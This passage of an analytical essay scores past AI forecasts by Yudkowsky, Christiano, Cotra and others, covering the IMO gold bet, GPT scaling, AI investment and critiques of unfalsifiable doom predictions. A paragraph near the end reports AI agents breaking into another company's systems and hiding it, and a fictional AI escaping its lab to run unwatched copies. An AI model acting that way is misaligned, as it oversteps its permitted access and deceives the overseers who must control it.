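Christiano also predicted that the chip designer Nvidia could not keep selling its chips at ten times their cost, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC. Yudkowsky had no counterprediction, and Christiano told him that he therefore couldn't later claim to have been proved right. Nvidia's shares went on to rise much faster than TSMC's, so Christiano's public prediction about the shares was wrong.

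On 3 November Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new system that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. He contrasted this with 200 million frames for DeepMind's earlier system MuZero, although MuZero seemed to reach a higher level. If the result was true, he wrote, it struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" for present-day AI.

The comparison turned out to be flawed. Yudkowsky soon noted that the original MuZero had needed 20 billion frames, not 200 million, but that the EfficientZero paper apparently considered only a more efficient version, which replays past frames. The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated that this version would need only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to reach the same level. Christiano estimated that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not unusual.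 DeepMind then published similar results, which suggested that outsiders had not overtaken it. Yudkowsky told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning credit for giving a higher probability to what happened.

He added that even if progress is jerky, most weeks will look smooth, so Christiano would gain a little credit most weeks and Yudkowsky would gain back more than he had lost once every year or two. This is correct, and it means that one result about Atari games settles very little. But it also means that somebody has to compare both men's forecasts with results over several years. Those forecasts must be on record beforehand, and Yudkowsky had supplied few of his.

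### The olympiad bet

The one numerical bet came out of the comments under the September conversation. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly six-problem contest for school students, and a gold medal usually takes four or five full solutions. Yudkowsky thought he might be more optimistic than Christiano about AI proving theorems, and said he would not be surprised at all if an AI won gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%, and the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 at less than 4%.

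A commenter noted that Metaculus forecasters gave about 8% for 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his own figure was at least 16%, and that he would have to look into it before saying how much higher. Christiano then checked some recent contests and raised his figure to 8% after finding that four solutions were enough for gold more often than he had remembered. Because winning gold depended a lot on the difficulty of that year's problems, he also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the contests.

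In early 2022 Christiano published the terms. An AI built before the contest had to reach gold under the contest's time limits in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. The stake was credit, which he measured in bits. A bit is a factor of two in how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster over another. Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%, but after emailing him Christiano treated this as a flat 16%. With Christiano at 8%, a gold would give Yudkowsky

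log2(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit

and four years without a gold would give Christiano

log2(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Neither man expected a gold. Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance, and even if that was exactly right, his expected gain was only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits. Christiano encouraged him to state a higher probability so that more would be at stake either way. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if there was a gold and lost about 0.44 if there wasn't.

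In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had each solved the same five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky therefore gets his one bit, and readers who commented under the published terms that month considered the result a win for him, or very close to one. Christiano has not posted a formal concession there.

Christiano's side forecast about the hardest problem held because of a rule he had written in advance. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6, usually the hardest. But Christiano had specified that problem 3 would count instead if it was a combinatorics problem and problem 6 was algebra. Both conditions were met that year, and AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and no AI solved it.

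Both men had warned against making much of the bet. Christiano first wrote that someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. When a commenter objected, he withdrew this as a recommendation, saying that neither of them had thought carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable not to update much. Yudkowsky had called their collection of predictions a "pretty bare portfolio".

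The result is even less informative, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on a scale where higher numbers mean harder problems. He rated the five that the models solved between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one 50, one of only three with that rating since 2000. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. So the contest had five problems within the known ability of AI and one far beyond it. Epoch AI thought the real achievement was reliability, because each model had a single attempt and made no logical errors in its five proofs.

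This weakens the bet less than it might seem to. Epoch AI compared the gold medal with what people knew about AI in the early summer of 2025, whereas the bet was about what Yudkowsky and Christiano expected in 2021. If AI could already solve such problems before the contest, progress had been faster than Christiano expected, regardless of which problems the contest included.

The gold is much weaker evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky had offered early success at the olympiad as a sign that his view was right, and rapid economic growth as a sign that Christiano's was. But Christiano had said that a gold could come well before any massive economic impact, and that only the date would surprise him. The capability also seems to have arrived in steps. No model did well at first on the US contest of March 2025, but by May Deep Think had solved one of its harder problems, and the golds followed in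 July. This is fast, but each system was only somewhat better than the last, which is roughly how Christiano expects AI to improve.

### Would GPT models level off?

Yudkowsky made two other claims that people can now compare with events, but he gave no probabilities for them. In his December 2021 essay, he suspected that GPT-type models would level off not far beyond GPT-3, which would put the plateau at about GPT-4. In the conversations, he had said he "would not be terribly surprised" if GPT-4 followed the trend on benchmarks but didn't seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation.

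Yudkowsky had already conceded that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view similar to Christiano's, held by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He said this when the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view. He also credited Amodei with predicting the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

If the guess was about large language models in general, it was wrong. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3 in conversation, and the models of 2026 are far better than GPT-4. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

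Yudkowsky's guess could also have been about scaling alone. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word of a text, and a scaled-up GPT-3 would be a larger network that does the same with more text. Since about 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and on letting models reason at length before they answer. A guess about scaling alone doesn't cover these methods. Because developers changed several things at once, it is hard to know how far scaling alone would have gone, so on this reading Yudkowsky may have been right.

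The narrow reading doesn't help Yudkowsky much against Karnofsky, who had bet on the GPT architecture plus further innovation. The models of 2026 fit that description. They could still stall before AGI, but they have gone well past the point where Yudkowsky suspected a plateau. He seems to have been too pessimistic about these methods, but readers can't tell by how much, because he gave no probability and didn't say which changes would take a model outside the GPT type.

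### Trillions of dollars before takeoff

In the September conversation, Christiano described the world he expected a few years before superintelligence. He estimated that AI research spending was about $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to reach something more like trillions. Google alone would spend hundreds of billions on automating AI research, chip production would expand enormously, and speculators would drive up the value of AI companies. Hopes of future profit would drive most of the spending, though he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model and asked for something earlier to bet on.

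A minute later he began to qualify this, saying that investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI, like Bitcoin, could make huge profits that regulators couldn't prevent. He could imagine AI earning a trillion dollars that way, for instance by talking lonely people out of their income, and setting off a trillion-dollar competition, but he didn't mainly expect this. About an hour after that, he wrote that there could be "a trillion bucks in what looks like AI R&D" and the AI that ends the world could still be a strange prototype away from the main effort. The next day he said it was also imaginable, though a bit less so, that the first path to lethal AGI would be at the very centre of the investment boom. A week later he told Shulman that massive use of AI chips was fairly plausible even if the wider economy stayed sluggish.

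By late 2026, much of what Christiano had described had happened. The largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres and chips, and had committed trillions to future spending. Investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars. Revenue was much further behind, with the leading AI developers each earning tens of billions a year. The world economy was nowhere near doubling in four years.

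Yudkowsky's "prohibited" remark was reacting to a whole scenario, including revenues in the trillions, that hasn't fully happened. Quoting it as a plain failed prediction would be unfair. By the end of the same conversation, he had also said that a trillion dollars of AI research was compatible with his view.

Christiano still deserves the credit for predicting the investment boom. He said his model predicted rapidly rising investment, while Yudkowsky's first reaction was that spending on this scale didn't fit his. Yudkowsky's reason also looks mistaken. He thought investment would need huge profits that regulators couldn't block, but companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars before AI had earned profits on that scale. After Yudkowsky's qualifications, his model counts only against a broad economic boom before takeoff, and that remains untested.

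## The charge of unfalsifiability and the replies, 2022 to 2026

People who call Yudkowsky's forecasts untestable often combine three complaints: that he takes credit for forecasts he never recorded, that the forecasts he did record were overconfident, and that his theory predicts nothing distinctive until everyone is dead. A forecast that failed was testable, so the complaints about overconfidence and untestability can't be about the same claims.

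### Credit without recorded forecasts

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts, moved their predicted date for general AI earlier, and Yudkowsky remarked that they had moved toward his view. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the pseudonymous critic Jotto (2022) compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when recessions come, and takes credit after every sell-off. Jotto argued that to earn credit, forecasters must record their predictions in advance, word them so that people agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck.

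Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that Yudkowsky had only said one Metaculus estimate was wrong, which doesn't require being better than Metaculus in general. Bensinger first conceded that Yudkowsky deserved no public credit, since he hadn't clearly said in advance that the estimate was too late. Bensinger withdrew this concession after rereading Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" remark in the December 2021 essay. The Metaculus date had since moved from 2052 to 2035. Bensinger still thought this justified only a very small update, because nobody had a full set of probabilities from Yudkowsky.

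Yudkowsky's record is therefore slightly better than the pundit's, because "well before 2050" conflicts with 2052. But other people's forecasts are a poor way to score it. The Metaculus date for general AI was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 that September, and later 2038. If Yudkowsky gets credit when the date moves toward his view, he should lose it when the date moves away, and neither move shows when AGI will arrive.

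Given the essay's subtitle, "The Trick That Never Works", Christiano thought Bensinger was making Yudkowsky sound more modest than he was. Christiano argued that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work has to say what works better and compare the two in public. He added that in 2013 he had expected programs to beat the best Go players within a few years, and that in discussions inside OpenAI he had put at least a 25% chance on language models scaling as well as they did. He admitted that these weren't explicit public predictions and shouldn't convince anyone, which is fair and applies equally to whatever Yudkowsky privately expected.

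Bensinger also warned against trusting only recorded predictions, since nearly everything a person knows comes from fitting ideas to past experience. This is a good reason for Yudkowsky to rely on his own model of AI, but a much weaker reason for others to credit him with foresight, because they can't tell what he would have said before the event.

### The charge of overconfidence

Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that people should be wary of adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty about doom, because his record on technology was at best fairly mixed. Garfinkel's examples included Yudkowsky's early predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team could build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel headed the list "some cherry-picked examples". He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, got the impression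 that a dramatic and confident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and written down the first cases that came to mind. He said he had planned to call them representative but realised he couldn't defend that description.

A selective list can't measure overconfidence. A well-calibrated person who makes fifty forecasts at 90% confidence will still get about five wrong, and a critic could write a post listing only those five. To show overconfidence, Garfinkel would have had to count the successes too. He later accepted much of this, saying that he should either have defended his conclusion about deference more explicitly or presented the post as some evidence on how reliable Yudkowsky's risk estimates are.

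He rejected the comparison of the early errors to a silly school essay, because few people in their early twenties conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to prevent it, and spend years on the work. The nanotechnology forecast also closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one. This makes it more relevant than an error picked at random, though it is still one case from a long time ago.

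An alignment researcher replied in the comments that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who opens up a new field, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. Garfinkel answered that being original is different from being well calibrated. The first person to take a danger seriously may have been right to do so and still be wrong about its probability, and decisions about funding and careers depend on whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%. Garfinkel seems right, because Yudkowsky's influence is a good reason to read his arguments but not to adopt his probability estimate.

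Yudkowsky says his successes include coming off better than the economist Robin Hanson in their debate about how fast AI would take off, and seeing the importance of AGI before most of the effective altruism movement did. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first depends on how one reads two sets of loosely worded arguments. Neither claim involves a forecast that anyone could score.

Jotto shared Garfinkel's post approvingly. Bensinger thought this was inconsistent, because if only numerical forecasts count as a track record, Yudkowsky has none and so can't have a bad one. Jotto replied that this rule would stop him from questioning nearly all pundits, because he couldn't formally score them. The dispute doesn't affect the AGI-by-2010 example, because that year passed without AGI.

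### Does the theory predict anything before doom?

In 2024, after MIRI announced that its public communications would centre on shutting down the development of advanced AI, Matthew Barnett replied in a long comment. He estimated that several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80% if there was no global pause, whereas he put it below 20%. He complained that they rarely made novel predictions about what would happen beforehand. He argued that a model of the world that supports such sweeping claims with high confidence should also yield predictions that help other people check it.

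A year later he and his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, made the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote that the AI safety community had no standard argument for them to answer, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's book came closest to one. An annotated copy posted on LessWrong, *mechanize work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, inserts objections into their text. The lack of a standard argument makes testing harder but is a separate problem from unfalsifiability, and the book at least partly solved it.

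One commenter under Barnett's 2024 post answered him with probability theory. Let E be some observation, such as language models turning out to work well. A consistent forecaster's present probability of doom must be the average of what it would be after seeing E and after not seeing it:

P(doom) = P(E) × P(doom | E) + P(not E) × P(doom | not E)

Suppose someone is 80% confident in a theory and thinks there is an even chance of seeing some observation E. If seeing E would raise their confidence to 90%, not seeing it must lower their confidence to 70%. MIRI seemed to have grown more confident as AI advanced. If observations caused this, other observations would have made MIRI less confident, so its theory was falsifiable all along.

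The mathematics is right, except that a person can also grow more confident by thinking of a new argument, without observing anything. It shows only that, if Yudkowsky is consistent, some possible observations would reassure him. It doesn't identify those observations, and Barnett's complaint was that MIRI hadn't either.

Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's older writing did contain expectations about how AI would develop, and that they had fared badly. He expected a small group to write a self-improving program, was dismissive of neural networks, and played down the importance of computing power. MIRI's old illustrations of the danger also featured wish-granting machines that carry out a request in a disastrous way, whereas language models mostly do what people mean. On this account, the theory made predictions and several failed, yet the conclusion stayed the same. That may be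 legitimate, since someone can be wrong about how AI will develop and still be right about the outcome, but it is unclear what evidence would change the conclusion.

The events of 2026 look better for him. The 2025 book contains a story in which an AI escapes from its laboratory and runs copies of itself on machines that nobody is watching. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and in many cases tried to hide it. The story was offered as fiction, not as a forecast, and plenty of other researchers expected AI agents to misbehave. Still, Yudkowsky did better than anyone who had thought that AIs trained to be helpful would reliably stay where their developers put them.

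### Are end points easier to predict?

Yudkowsky's main defence, as Barnett quoted it, is that "predicting endpoints is easier than predicting intermediate points". Barnett called this a cop-out because intermediate points are usually easier to predict.

In some systems, the outcome is easier to predict than its timing or the steps that lead to it. One defender gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 2^(−60), or about one in a billion billion. MIRI most often uses the example of chess. A beginner can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but can predict that it will win. Soares used the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen as his example in an interview reported by Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k)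 in a decade*. He is sure of the result but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate. The book makes the same argument, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The next few years of AI are hard to picture, but the "one easy call" is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

We know these end points because we have watched the process many times. Physicists measured half-lives on huge numbers of atoms, and Stockfish has an enormous record of games. Nobody has watched a superhuman AI, so confidence about where it leads has to come from an argument about AI, which the comparison doesn't provide. Barnett asked three questions that, in chess, the rules settle in advance: why humans and AIs would be two sides in a zero-sum game at all, whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning would mean killing everyone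 or just ending up with more resources.

Another objection is that a correct theory about an eventual outcome usually implies something about what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, even without knowing its colour. Scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070. A defender of MIRI replied that Leonardo da Vinci could tell from birds that people would be able to fly, long before anyone knew how. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible, that people will one day build it, and that it could be dangerous. But the da Vinci example supports only claims of that kind, since seeing birds gave nobody grounds to say what aircraft would do to the world.

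Barnett demands bold predictions about nearer events from Yudkowsky, much as Yudkowsky did from Cotra in 2021. The end-point defence gives Yudkowsky a reason to treat the two cases differently. On that defence, the date Cotra forecasts would be harder to predict than the extinction Yudkowsky forecasts, because a date is a point on the path, like the minute in which the atom decays, and extinction is where Yudkowsky thinks the path ends.

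This defence works only in part. Cotra gave a wide distribution rather than a single year, and she could use the same defence, since some of the noise in annual progress averages out over thirty years. More importantly, near-certainty about extinction requires detailed knowledge of how training shapes an AI's goals and whether developers can notice and correct bad ones. Researchers can study both in current systems. By the standard Yudkowsky applied to Cotra, someone with a model that good should be able to make surprising, correct predictions about those experiments. The defence also doesn't cover "well before 2050", which is a claim about a date.

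### Scoring "well before 2050"

In a 2025 exchange about Open Philanthropy's old forecasts, people disagreed over whether the phrase counts as a forecast. Some thought it clearly did, because Yudkowsky said the date was too late and it now looks too late. Others argued that if he meant something like 50% by 2040, the gap between his view and the biological anchors report, which gave about 25%, was small.

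With those numbers, AGI by 2040 would favour Yudkowsky over the report by

log2(0.50/0.25) = 1 bit

This is the same amount of credit he won from Christiano over the mathematics olympiad. If 2040 passes without AGI, the report gains log2(0.75/0.50) ≈ 0.58 bits. The phrase is therefore a forecast, since it can score worse than the report, but one result would be weak evidence of who understands AI better. Doubling the probability could still matter a great deal to somebody planning a career or a budget.

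The 50% is someone else's guess at what Yudkowsky meant, and his score depends on it, particularly if AGI comes early. Cotra's model gave AGI a 10% chance by 2031. Suppose Yudkowsky thought at the end of 2021 that AGI had the same chance of arriving every year. With a median of 2035, he would have given it a 39% chance by the end of 2031, and if it arrived by then he would score 2.0 bits more than Cotra's model. With a median of 2040, the figures would be 31% and 1.6 bits, and with 2045, 25% and 1.3 bits. Because he named no year, readers can choose among these medians after the fact, and his admirers and critics will choose differently.

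The gap also closed quickly. Once Cotra had moved to about 2040 in 2022, the two of them may have had the same median.

### What he has said about timing since

Yudkowsky made his most specific later statement in a February 2024 *Guardian* interview. He said that, if forced to give probabilities, he felt humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, and that it could be two years or ten. This is vaguer than a probability distribution, and it is about how long people will survive rather than when AGI will arrive. But it is much narrower than "well before 2050", and it is fair to hold it against him if little has happened by the mid-2030s.

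*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no date. Its title is a conditional, and its argument would be the same if nobody could build superhuman AI before 2080. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review published for the book's anniversary in September 2026, recounts a year in which AI agents learned to automate hours-long programming tasks, acquired the hacking ability of a nation state, and got loose on the internet. The subtitle suggests that the end is approaching but gives no date.

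Soares was more definite the following month. Gioino reports that when Soares was asked whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he said it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". He hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years. If we take his figure as 55% and compare it with a sceptic's 10%, survival to October 2036 would be log2(0.90/0.45) = 1 bit of evidence for the sceptic's forecast over his. Co-writing a book with Soares doesn't commit Yudkowsky to Soares's forecast.

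Soares also said that he doesn't think the outcome is inevitable and does everything he can to stop it. If governments halted AI development and everyone lived, the claim that superhuman AI would have killed them would go untested. This is normal for warnings and doesn't make them wrong, but it means that survival would refute the book only if somebody had already built superhuman AI with current methods.

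### A deadline in 2028, and the forecasts of late 2026

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people who fear AI will soon end the world agree beforehand on when to reconsider that prediction, to stop it from drifting. Valentine called this a "collective stop loss order", after the orders investors place to sell a share automatically if it falls to a set price, so that they can't talk themselves into holding on. If things were still much the same in 2028, Valentine thought, they should take that as a reason to calm down.

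Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. For them, reaching 2028 without AGI would be weak evidence. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI, someone whose median in mid-2025 was ten years away would have given an 84% chance of reaching 2028 without it, while a sceptic whose median was 35 years away would have given 95%. That outcome would therefore favour the sceptic by less than 0.2 bits of evidence. Another commenter expected both sides to feel vindicated.

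By November 2026, though, several forecasters had moved their dates into Valentine's window. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed AI scenarios, revised its forecasts after METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of its authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team in the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks these forecasts go a little too far.

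| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in October or November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Potential takeover by AI | Within 6 to 12 months |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
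| Soares | Human extinction | More than 50% within ten years |

The rows refer to different events, so they don't contradict one another. Christiano, who defended gradual progress in 2021, now gives one of the nearest dates.

In 2021 Yudkowsky advised people to plan on no more than two years of warning, and the speed of these revisions partly supports him. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November, but they now infer a speedup of that size from METR's report. They forecast AI professionally, and they missed an important development less than three months ahead.

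They missed the acceleration, however, and their dates moved much less. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had already given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's original scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in 2025 and depicted the takeoff in 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. If it comes then, the group's forecast will have been close, with more than two years' notice.

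The people closest to the work also forecast fairly well, which counts against an argument that relied on the examples of Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Events they expected in six months mostly took six to eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitics, were the least accurate and expected far too little progress. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November's revisions, arguing that people should have updated earlier because the companies had been describing their internal pace for months.

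None of this can confirm that AGI's timing becomes predictable only shortly before it arrives, because nobody yet knows whether AGI is close. Forecasters have been surprised before and could be overreacting now. But some of their forecasts can soon be scored. If AI cannot automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027, anyone who gave that a 65% chance of happening will score log2(0.90/0.35) ≈ 1.4 bits worse on a logarithmic scoring rule than a sceptic who gave it 10%. Nobody can score Yudkowsky this way, since he has given no probability for 2027.
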